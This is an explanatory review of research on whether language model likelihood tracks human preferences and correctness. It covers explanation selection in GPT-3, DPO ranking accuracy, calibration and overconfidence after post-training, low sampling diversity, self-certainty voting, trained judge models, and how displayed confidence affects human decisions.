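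People's writing mixes predictable and surprising words, as the hypothesis requires. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked where each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles ranked among five open models' predictions. The median human choice was the model's first or second prediction, but 18% of choices fell outside the top ten and 8% outside the top 50. The surprising choices were mostly in content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, 42% of tokens in content words fell outside the top ten, compared with 12% in function words such as "the" and "of".

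But text with human-like statistics isn't necessarily good. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained detectors to tell human text from machine text using only the average log-likelihood per token and the variety of the wording. They then compared 300 human quality ratings from an earlier study with a detector's estimates of the probability that each text was machine-written. The Spearman correlation was 0.097, not significantly different from zero. With 300 ratings, a true correlation much above 0.2 is unlikely.

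The detector uses variety of wording as well as likelihood, and it can give a high machine probability to both repetitive text and gibberish. This figure is therefore not a correlation between ratings and likelihood, and it doesn't contradict the rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found. The average ratings in the same data fit the likelihood trap. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, had the lowest average at 2.00 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for contrastive search, which penalises repetition, and 3.26 for human writing.

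The closest thing to a recent test of likelihood is Jiang and colleagues' study of open-ended requests. They used each language model's *perplexity* as its score, which is the average log-likelihood per token converted to a positive number, with lower values for more probable text. Their finding that scores matched people's judgements less well on replies of similar quality therefore applies directly to likelihood. Preference tuning doesn't guarantee a closer match. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), most of the models that best matched people's judgements of word order were base models.

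### Choosing among five explanations

Products often have to choose between several candidate outputs for the same question. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, using a version of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without instruction tuning. They used 250 test questions from each of two datasets. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. SNLI tests *sentence inference*, deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither.

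The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each question and asked it to explain the answer, with 8 to 24 worked examples in the prompt. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer, so they supplied the correct answer and told raters to treat it as correct. The study therefore measures whether people accept an explanation, separately from whether the model can answer the question.

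GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question. It wrote the first by taking the most probable token at every step, and the other four by random sampling. A sample was more probable than the first explanation on fewer than 4% of questions. Three raters then voted yes or no on each explanation, which counted as acceptable only if all three voted yes.

| | Commonsense | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|
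| First choice acceptable | 46.3% | 31.5% |
| Average sampled explanation acceptable | 25.1% | 11.3% |
| At least one of the five acceptable | 79.5% | 51.2% |

A single random sample was much less likely to pass than the first choice. But on a third of the commonsense questions and a fifth of the inference questions, the first choice failed and at least one of the four samples passed.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that all three raters must agree. If two out of three are enough, the first choice passes on 77.9% of commonsense questions and at least one of the five passes on 97.7%. For sentence inference, the figures are 51.0% and 79.5%. Alternatives still help under the looser rule, but a system that shows only the first choice scores much better than it does when all three must agree.

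Finding the acceptable explanation is a separate problem, so Wiegreffe and colleagues compared several ways of picking one of the five. One method picked the explanation with the highest likelihood according to GPT-3. Another used a filter, a smaller language model that they had trained on raters' votes about other questions. The filter read the question, the answer and an explanation, and predicted whether people would accept the explanation. These are the shares of test questions on which each method picked an acceptable one:

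| Selector | Commonsense | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3's likelihood | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter trained on human votes | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Oracle selection | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The paper reports these figures separately from the earlier ones, and the two sets shouldn't be mixed because the underlying data must differ slightly. On commonsense questions, picking by likelihood scores 52.0% here, while the first choice passed 46.3% of the time in the earlier figures. The two methods pick different explanations on only 2.8% of questions, too few to account for the 5.7-point gap. Comparing the filter's 59.9% with the earlier 46.3% would make the filter look better than it is.

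Likelihood therefore only partly predicts which explanations people prefer. On Landesberg's recovery scale, where random choice scores 0% and oracle selection scores 100%, choosing by likelihood scores 42% on commonsense questions and 46% on sentence inference. The filter, which was trained on people's votes, scores 57% and 64%, so the votes contained useful information that GPT-3's probabilities lacked. A version of the filter trained on one random vote per explanation, instead of three, did almost as well, at 57.4% and 38.5%.

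The filter's advantage may be smaller with new raters. When a separate group judged the sentence-inference explanations, the filter scored 35.0%, likelihood 31.6% and oracle selection 46.4%. The filter's lead over likelihood fell from 6.7 points to 3.4, or about eight questions out of 250. Another version of the filter, which was given the explanation without the question, scored 47.3% on commonsense and 30.9% on inference. These scores are not far below likelihood's, so a good part of what raters accepted could be identified from the wording alone.

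Likelihood was a worse guide to whether an explanation was good enough to show. The researchers put the explanations for all the questions in one list, sorted by score, and measured *average precision*, which is high when the acceptable explanations are near the top. On commonsense questions, likelihood scored 45.6 and the filter 64.0, while giving every explanation the same score would give 31.8. This 18-point gap between likelihood and the filter is more than twice the gap for picking one explanation per question. One likely reason is that total likelihood also varies with an explanation's length and subject.

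### Why users might not find the good explanation

The oracle figure of 82.0% means that at least one of the five explanations was usually acceptable. It doesn't measure how often users would find that explanation, because oracle selection relies on the raters' votes, which a user wouldn't have. The raters judged each explanation separately, yes or no, instead of choosing one of the five, and they knew which answer to treat as correct. Real users would have to compare the explanations while still unsure of the answer, and only studies of people who see several answers test directly how well they do this.

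Some of the gap between likelihood and oracle selection is also probably luck. Raters disagreed about 44% of the commonsense explanations in the test set. Imagine five equally good explanations, each of which any rater accepts with a probability of 70%. The chance that all three raters accept a particular explanation is 0.7³ = 34%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the five, if the votes are independent, is

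1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ ≈ 88%

Oracle selection would score 88% here, even though all the explanations are equally good and no selector could beat 34% without seeing the ratings. A fourth rater would accept the oracle's pick only 70% of the time, the same as any other explanation. The filter beat likelihood on questions it had not seen in training, so the real explanations did differ in quality. But it is unknown how much of the remaining gap a perfect selector could close.

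No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a current model, so its percentages apply only to GPT-3. When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, it got only 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the inference questions right. A current model's first explanation would probably pass much more often, leaving less room for alternatives to help. But more of its candidates would be similar in quality, and Jiang and colleagues found that likelihood matched human ratings less well in such cases.

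### What raters reward in an explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked raters about specific qualities of the explanations and calculated how strongly each one went with acceptability:

| Quality | Spearman correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | 0.31 |
| Clear enough to judge as true or false by itself | 0.25 |
| Supports the answer | 0.22 |
| Factually true | 0.17 |
| Right amount of information | 0.16 |
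| Adds new information | 0.05 |

None of these correlations is strong, so no single quality explains what people accept. Acceptance correlates more strongly with grammar than with truth, but this may partly reflect which explanations the researchers included. They pooled GPT-3's first choices with human-written explanations from three datasets, one of which contained many ungrammatical explanations that raters also found unacceptable for other reasons.

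New information mattered more when the choice was between GPT-3's own candidates than it did in the table, where it looks almost irrelevant. On the 156 commonsense questions where the filter didn't pick GPT-3's first choice, raters scored the filter's picks much higher for new information (0.7 against 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1) and for support for the answer (0.9 against 0.5). GPT-3's first choices were more grammatical (1.0 against 0.8) and slightly more factual (0.8 against 0.7). Its most probable explanations tended to be well written but to add little to what was already in the question, as the expected-information hypothesis predicts.

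One commonsense question, for example, was where to find an auditorium with only one person speaking, and the answer was a university campus. The model's most probable explanation was that auditoriums are for lectures and that one person speaking is probably giving a lecture, which is true but doesn't mention a campus. The filter picked the explanation that universities often use their auditoriums for lectures. Raters accepted the filter's pick but not the most probable explanation.

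Raters' preference for detail also conflicts with raw likelihood, which falls with every additional token. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had people and language models rate explanations of a system's recommendations. An explanation's word count correlated with people's ratings at 0.458 and with the models' ratings at 0.506. People may have valued the extra detail or simply been impressed by length, and the correlation doesn't show which. Some of people's other preferences agree with likelihood. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research from 2025 showing that people who compare replies tend to favour familiar text, to which models also assign high probability.

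Raters also found GPT-3's commonsense explanations equally acceptable whether or not the model could answer the question itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues had given it the correct answer to explain, but a model that can explain an answer it wouldn't have given might also write a convincing explanation of a wrong one. They advised against using such explanations in real products until researchers understand this better.

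Explanations from newer models don't always lead to better decisions either. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people read explanations by GPT, Claude and Gemini models and then decided whether a text was written by a human or by AI. They were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. With GPT's explanations, they called 66% of the human texts human, but also 63% of the AI texts, so the explanations left them leaning towards "human" without helping them tell the two apart. This task is hard for anyone, and explanations may help more with easier decisions.

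### When people agree with the reasons but not the decision

Personal dilemmas may have no correct answer, and people can like an adviser's reasons while rejecting its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of agreement. They gave 121 participants a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to work out which decision best fit each participant's values in each of eight everyday dilemmas. Participants then read replies from three AI advisers and chose the one they would want to ask.

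One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the three advisers replied as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation and reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision, same reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Same decision, different reasons | Go, because it shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
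| Opposite decision, same reasons | Stay home, because a lasting friendship means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The shares cover all eight dilemmas, and the adviser with the opposite decision led each of the others by a statistically significant margin. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative while respecting what they care about.

However, the design could also explain this result, because two of the three advisers always recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured. They therefore split the choices of everyone who wanted to hear that recommendation, and together they received 60%. When the decision was the same, matching the participant's reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%). The researchers also wrote replies that gave the opposite decision and different reasons, but they didn't show these to participants,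 so the study can't show whether shared reasons matter when an adviser disagrees. Nor did they ask participants what they would actually do, so some people who chose the "opposite" decision may have already agreed with it.

Either way, the result is a problem for any system that gives each reply one fixed score, because how often people choose a reply depends partly on the other replies shown with it. Two similar replies can split people's choices, so that each loses to a third reply that most people did not choose.

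Preferences also changed with what the adviser would do. When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, the opposite-decision adviser lost its lead, and no adviser was clearly ahead. This time participants could also refuse all three, and they did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. They chose without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so their answers reflect general impressions of each adviser more than judgements of particular advice.

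## How does post-training change a model's ranking and confidence?

Post-training usually makes a model more accurate and its replies better liked, but it improves the model's scoring of its own replies less. After training on human preferences, a model often still gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one. It also tends to become overconfident, and its samples become more alike. But its probabilities still contain useful information that some selection methods and specially trained judges can use.

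### How the training loss can fall while the wrong reply stays ahead

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model*, and measures how far each reply's log-likelihood has moved since training began:

shift = log P(reply) in the trained model − log P(reply) in the reference model

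For each pair of replies that people compared, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−β × (shift of preferred reply − shift of rejected reply)))

The setting β controls how close the model stays to its reference model. The loss falls whenever the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if it is still much less likely than the rejected one.

Suppose people prefer the long reply about Glasgow to "York". In the earlier example their log-likelihoods were −11.4 and −1.0, so York starts out more than 30,000 times as probable. With β at 0.1, a common choice, training could lead to any of these results:

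| | Long reply | York | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −11.4 | −1.0 | 0.69 |
| Long reply rises, York falls | −7.4 | −3.0 | 0.44 |
| Both fall, York by more | −12.4 | −8.0 | 0.44 |
| The two become equal | −5.4 | −5.4 | 0.30 |

When the loss reaches 0.44, it has fallen by more than a third, but York is still about 80 times as probable as the long reply. The loss can fall this far even while both replies become less probable.

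Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the rejected reply starts with a lead of c in log-likelihood, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair has fallen to log(1 + e^(−βc)). Small differences per token add up over a long reply. A lead of 0.1 per token over 200 tokens makes c = 20, so with β = 0.1 the loss has to fall to 0.13.

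Chen and colleagues tested how often DPO corrects the order in practice by training three small open models on a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. They describe Pythia 2.8B in most detail. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had ranked wrongly at the start. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. Accuracy rose substantially only with much more training, long after the model had begun to overfit.

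### Ranking accuracy after preference training

Chen and colleagues also tested finished models that other developers had released. Most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. To judge how bad this is, they worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of people prefer one reply, perfect training multiplies that reply's probability relative to the other by

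(α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

If β is 0.1 and 60% of people prefer the long reply, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and York would still be more than 500 times as probable. If 75% prefer the long reply, the multiplier is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is just enough to make that reply more probable than York. Even perfect training can therefore leave some pairs in the wrong order, because it balances people's preferences against the reference model's probabilities.

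The real models fell far short of this ideal. The table gives their accuracy on one set of human comparisons, with the median ideal over a range of values for β:

| Model | Per-token score | Ideal | Whole-reply score | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

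The whole-reply figures are below 50% at least partly because people tend to prefer longer replies, while raw log-likelihood favours shorter ones. The per-token score removes much of this bias, but accuracy is still barely above chance. The ideal may be too high, since the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, and a few raters can easily agree by luck. On one of the other datasets, a model also had to put four replies in exactly the right order to count as correct, and guessing would do that only once in 24 tries.

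A more basic limitation is that the replies came from existing datasets. A model that ranks other models' text poorly might do better with its own samples. A model can also write better replies without correctly ranking a fixed set. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's replies with a baseline's. The model's win rate at first rose with its ranking accuracy, but later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

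DPO does produce another score, the shift in each reply's log-likelihood during training, which should follow preferences more closely. In the second row of the table of log-likelihoods, the long reply has risen by 4 and York has fallen by 2, so ranking by shift puts the long reply first. Calculating the shift requires access to the model from before preference training, which outside users often don't have.

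The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on somewhat newer models in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, and also found a weak link between probability and preference. They asked post-trained models which of two replies was better, then checked whether a model was more likely to agree with people when it gave its verdict a higher probability. Across three models and four datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The two largest models reached about 0.75 on Arena comparisons, but no model exceeded 0.56 on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies.

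### The trade-off between probability and quality

Preference training can also make a model's better-liked replies less probable by the standards of the model it started from. In the usual theory, the trained model gives each reply

log P(after) = log P(before) + reward / β − a constant

where "before" and "after" refer to preference training. In a large random sample of replies, the average of log P(after) is almost fixed. If one sample has a higher average reward than another, its average log P(before) must therefore be lower. For example, if the left side averages −40 and the constant is zero, a sample could combine an average log P(before) of −60 with an average reward term of 20, or −55 with 15.

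Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, proved this result and tested it on a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B. They generated replies to 1,000 prompts with 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature (a higher temperature makes sampling more random). They then drew large samples of replies from each combination. The correlation between the samples' average reward and average log-likelihood was −0.93, but the correlation between reward and log-likelihood for individual replies was 0.38.

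The figure for individual replies is the relevant one for choosing between candidates, and it suggests that probability is a weak but positive guide. However, it pools replies to different prompts, so it may partly reflect some prompts being easier than others. The −0.93 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the samples came from the same 25 combinations. "Quality" in this study is a reward model's score, so neither number directly measures what people think. The trade-off is mainly a reason not to use the original model's likelihood to judge the overall quality of a preference-trained model.

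### Why base models are calibrated and many assistants are not

A model's confidence that an answer is *correct* can be accurate even if its probabilities are only weakly related to what people like. This is often true of base models.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sampling 50 replies to each question and measuring how many agreed in meaning. A model is *semantically calibrated* if, for example, on questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of the replies, that answer is right 70% of the time.

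It's surprising that this ever works, since base models learn only to predict the next token. The explanation is that poor calibration would leave an easy improvement unused. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer 70% on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Considering just the choice between the favourite and everything else, its average loss is

−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.70

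Lowering the probability to 60% reduces this loss to 0.67. Training for next-token prediction should find such a simple improvement, as long as the model can estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing. It needs that estimate to adjust its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that training finds these improvements, and support the assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

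By contrast, training that maximises a reward pushes a model to always give the answer with the highest expected reward. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, and the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Giving the answers in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always giving the first earns 0.60. If the model learned to always give the first, its samples would show 100% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Keeping the model close to a reference model limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive.

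Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration for another reason. A model solving a hard mathematics problem usually can't predict its final answer before doing the work, so it can't adjust the probabilities of its early tokens to match its chances of being right.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, difficult factual questions, and school and competition mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly by being overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only supervised instruction tuning were better calibrated. This comparison is the most direct evidence about preference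 training, but it covers only one model family.

Reasoning made models underconfident on some problems and overconfident on others. On school mathematics, a model's most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples, so the model looked underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on competition problems. A correction fitted to one kind of problem could therefore make confidence less accurate on another.

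### Models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own

The way developers set up a conversation adds to the overconfidence. A *chat template* marks which text came from the user and which came from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried to separate the effect of this format from that of post-training. They gave six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models multiple-choice exam questions and took confidence from the token probabilities of the options. These are the averages over the six pairs:

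| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Most of the loss in calibration came with post-training, and a little more came with the chat template. Accuracy improved at each step, so the most accurate version was also the worst calibrated.

The researchers then asked the instruction-tuned models to rate given answers. They took every option for each question, right or wrong, and presented it either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Apart from small changes in wording, only the apparent source of the answer differed. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by the following average amounts:

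| How the model gave its confidence | Increase |
|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 percentage points |
| A percentage | 18 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. We would expect the opposite if the models were simply deferring to the user. The result fits Kim and Kang's finding that the text around an answer can change its score a lot.

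Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then asking how likely the answer is to be right. This reduced calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model expressed its confidence. But the test favoured any method that lowers confidence, because only one option in four was right and the models were so overconfident that their ratings of the four options added up to well over 100%. Even when the answers were presented as the user's, the total was at least 135%.

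The remedy also doesn't necessarily improve the ranking, since lowering every candidate's confidence equally leaves the order unchanged. For comparing candidates, presenting them all in the same way matters more, because a candidate shown as the model's own would have an unfair advantage.

### Why repeated sampling may not produce real alternatives

Candidates for a shortlist need to differ, and the usual way to get them is to sample the same model several times. This works less well after instruction tuning. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one answer per call. It chose A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

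Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. Temperature divides the gap between two options' log-probabilities, and on some of these tasks the top option led by more than 14. To turn a lead of 14 into a 70–30 split, the temperature T has to satisfy

14 / T = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

which gives a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

To find out where the problem arises, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They gave it five target distributions and measured the total variation distance between each target and 200 sampled answers, where 0 is a perfect match:

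| Stage | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Sampling became less accurate at every stage. DPO added slightly more error than supervised tuning did, but preference training can't be the whole explanation. Error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which its developers say had only supervised tuning. Additional training alone doesn't explain the increase either. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary data, mostly code, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all these comparisons use fairly small models.

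The harm from supervised tuning is compatible with the better calibration of the supervised Mistral model in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, because a model can be well calibrated and still be bad at varying its answers, or the reverse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on factual questions, while Jang's tests measured whether a model can follow an instruction to vary its answers.

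GPT-4o was much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the probabilities or a list of examples, its average distance from the target distribution was 0.03, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 across eight methods of asking for single answers. This gap is partly artificial because the prompt stated the target. Opinion surveys are a fairer test, since the model has to know how people answered. On 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, the model's descriptions were 0.22 away from the real results, while answers from 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away.

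Low variety makes a shortlist less useful even if the model can produce other good answers. Applying more of Qwen2.5's instruction-tuning update raised the average probability of its most likely answer from 0.59 to 0.95. At 0.59, five samples would include at least one different answer 93% of the time, compared with 23% at 0.95. The user would then usually get the same answer five times, and a confidence score based on agreement would be 100%.

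One way round this is to ask for several different answers in a single call, and another is to change the wording of the prompt between calls. On the Pew questions, varying the phrasing, the order of the options and the position of the persona reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. On five open-ended tasks, rewording the prompt raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98, which is like having 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Entropy measures only variety, not whether the additional answers were good enough to show anyone.

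### Selecting answers by the model's own certainty

A post-trained model's probabilities can still help to select *correct* answers. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, used the model's whole distribution at each step instead of just the probability of the token it chose. For a vocabulary of V tokens, their score is

self-certainty = average over steps of [−(1/V) × sum over all tokens of log(V × probability)]

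The score is zero when every token is equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

Average log-likelihood tended to be higher for longer responses and was often high for responses with no usable answer, such as repetitive ones. The second problem resembles the likelihood trap in open-ended writing. Self-certainty was largely unaffected by length and was lower for responses without an answer.

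Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty beat taking a single sample, but majority voting was better still. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving each one a vote worth (N − rank + 1)^p, where p sets how much the ranking counts. Suppose p is 1, the two most certain of five responses are Glasgow, and the other three are York. York wins a majority vote by three to two, but Glasgow wins the weighted vote by 5 + 4 = 9 to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

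They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with problems in mathematics and in predicting the output of computer programs:

| Method | Competition mathematics, 64 samples | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 49.1% | 47.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Majority vote | 63.4% | 56.1% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 64.1% | 56.5% |

The weighted vote does only slightly better than ordinary voting, and the table uses the value of p with the best average result. Two lower values did almost as well, but the highest value tested did worse than ordinary voting. Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. On programming tasks, where every sample may be a different program, choosing by self-certainty beat the standard method of taking the most probable token at each step. The programs were still judged by whether they worked, so the results don't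 show that self-certainty can find the essay or explanation that people would like best.

### Training judges to predict how people will divide

When the target is preference, another option is to train a separate judge model to predict what share of people will prefer each reply. Li and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, using 50,000 votes for each. They trained one judge on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, using supervised learning on the vote shares, and another on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score.

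A judge can learn how much people disagree from single votes, because the votes' errors average out over many similar pairs. If people split 60–40, always giving the favourite a probability of 1 results in an average Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 from giving it 0.6.

The results for judges built on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, were as follows. Squared error measures the distance from the true vote shares:

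| Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 77.7% |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Trained on 5,000 pairs, ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Trained on 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |

Training the judge on more pairs helped more than collecting more votes per pair. When the two replies swapped places, the judge trained on single votes gave the same verdict 89% of the time, up from 73% without training. But temperature scaling, which only adjusts the existing probabilities, achieved the lowest calibration error and needed no retraining.

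The votes in this table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that the researchers instructed to answer as various invented people. This is a serious limitation, because a model's answers may vary too little to stand in for real disagreement. Li and colleagues also ran one test with human judgements, using about 1,000 pairs that three experts had each rated. The judge trained on single votes matched the experts' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This shows that the training carried over to human preferences, but the test only checked agreement with the majority, so it didn't measure whether the judge predicted how people would divide.

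Jin and colleagues trained on human preferences directly, with the narrower goal of predicting when a judge model will agree with people. They showed the judge each pair many times, with a different set of example preferences in the prompt each time. A small neural network then learned to combine the judge's probabilities into one confidence score that ranks cases of agreement above cases of disagreement. This raised the AUROC from between 0.53 and 0.75 for the judge's raw probabilities to between 0.64 and 0.79. The method as described takes a lot of computation, with up to 155 prompts for each pair.

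Better ranking still didn't make the judges reliable on every dataset. Jin and colleagues used the scores to let a series of three judge models decide only the pairs they were confident about. The goal was at least 85% agreement with people in at least 90% of repeated trials. On Arena comparisons, the judges decided 56% of pairs and reached 85% agreement in 93% of trials. On Anthropic's comparisons, they decided 37% of pairs and reached 85% agreement in only 52% of trials.

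## Does showing people the model's confidence improve their choices?

Showing a model's confidence next to its answer often changes how much people trust the answer, but it usually doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In one, hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept the model's answers, but no more accurate. In another, people's acceptance of the model's answers depended more on how accurate they had seen it be than on its stated confidence.

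Some experiments compare a scored answer with a prediction set, but a fair comparison requires knowing how well the score works by itself. One reason it might fail is overconfidence. Even a perfectly calibrated score can fail, because users also have their own opinion of each answer. A score that is right on average can be too high when the user feels sure and too low when the user has doubts.

### How calibrated confidence can still lead to bad decisions

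*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The person starts with some confidence that "yes" is right, sees the model's confidence and then decides. The paper calls a person rational if higher confidence, their own or the model's, never makes them less willing to say yes. A rational doctor who treats a patient when she and the model are both 70% confident would also treat the patient if both were 80% confident.

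A proof shows that following such a rule can exclude the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the person is right more often when they feel more confident.

Suppose a model answers 200 quiz questions, and a user has to accept or reject each answer. Accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Before seeing the model's confidence, the user feels either doubtful or fairly sure that the answer is right. These numbers are invented:

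| Model's confidence | User doubtful | User fairly sure | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 of 60 right (75%) | 15 of 40 right (38%) | 60 of 100 right |
| 80% | 24 of 40 right (60%) | 56 of 60 right (93%) | 80 of 100 right |
| Both | 69 of 100 right | 71 of 100 right | 140 of 200 right |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the user's feeling about an answer is slightly informative. But when the model shows 60%, the answer has a 75% chance of being right if the user is doubtful and a 38% chance if the user is fairly sure. This could happen if the user feels sure about familiar names and the model often gives 60% to familiar names that are wrong, like York in the earlier example.

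The best policy is to reject only the answers that the model scores at 60% and the user feels fairly sure about. This gives 45 + 25 + 24 + 56 = 150 good decisions out of 200, or 75%. But a user who is rational in this sense would never accept a 60% answer when doubtful and reject one when fairly sure. If they accept 60% answers when doubtful, they must accept all the others too. They then make 140 good decisions, or 70%, the same as if they accepted every answer without looking at the confidence figures. If they reject 60% answers when doubtful, they make at most 120 good decisions.

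A better model wouldn't necessarily solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the model's confidence is the true probability given the model's inputs. The user may know something that isn't in those inputs, as a doctor does after examining a patient.

### Fitting the figure to the user's own confidence

A model's confidence is *human-aligned* if the chance that "yes" is right never falls when the model's confidence, the person's confidence, or both rise. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest fall in that chance. In the quiz example, when the model's confidence is 60%, the chance is 75% if the person is doubtful but 37.5% if they are fairly sure, so the error is 0.375.

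If the maximum alignment error is zero, at least one rational rule is as good as the best possible policy. When a good decision is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the best rational rule falls short of the best policy by at most 2.5 times that error. An error of 0.02 would therefore lower the share of good decisions by at most five percentage points.

A stronger form of calibration, called *multicalibration*, guarantees human-alignment. It requires the model's confidence to be calibrated separately at each level of the user's own confidence:

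P(answer is right | model's confidence is b, user's own confidence is h) = b, for every b and h

With multicalibration, a displayed 60% means a 60% chance however sure the user felt beforehand. Ordinary calibration requires this only on average across all levels of the user's initial confidence.

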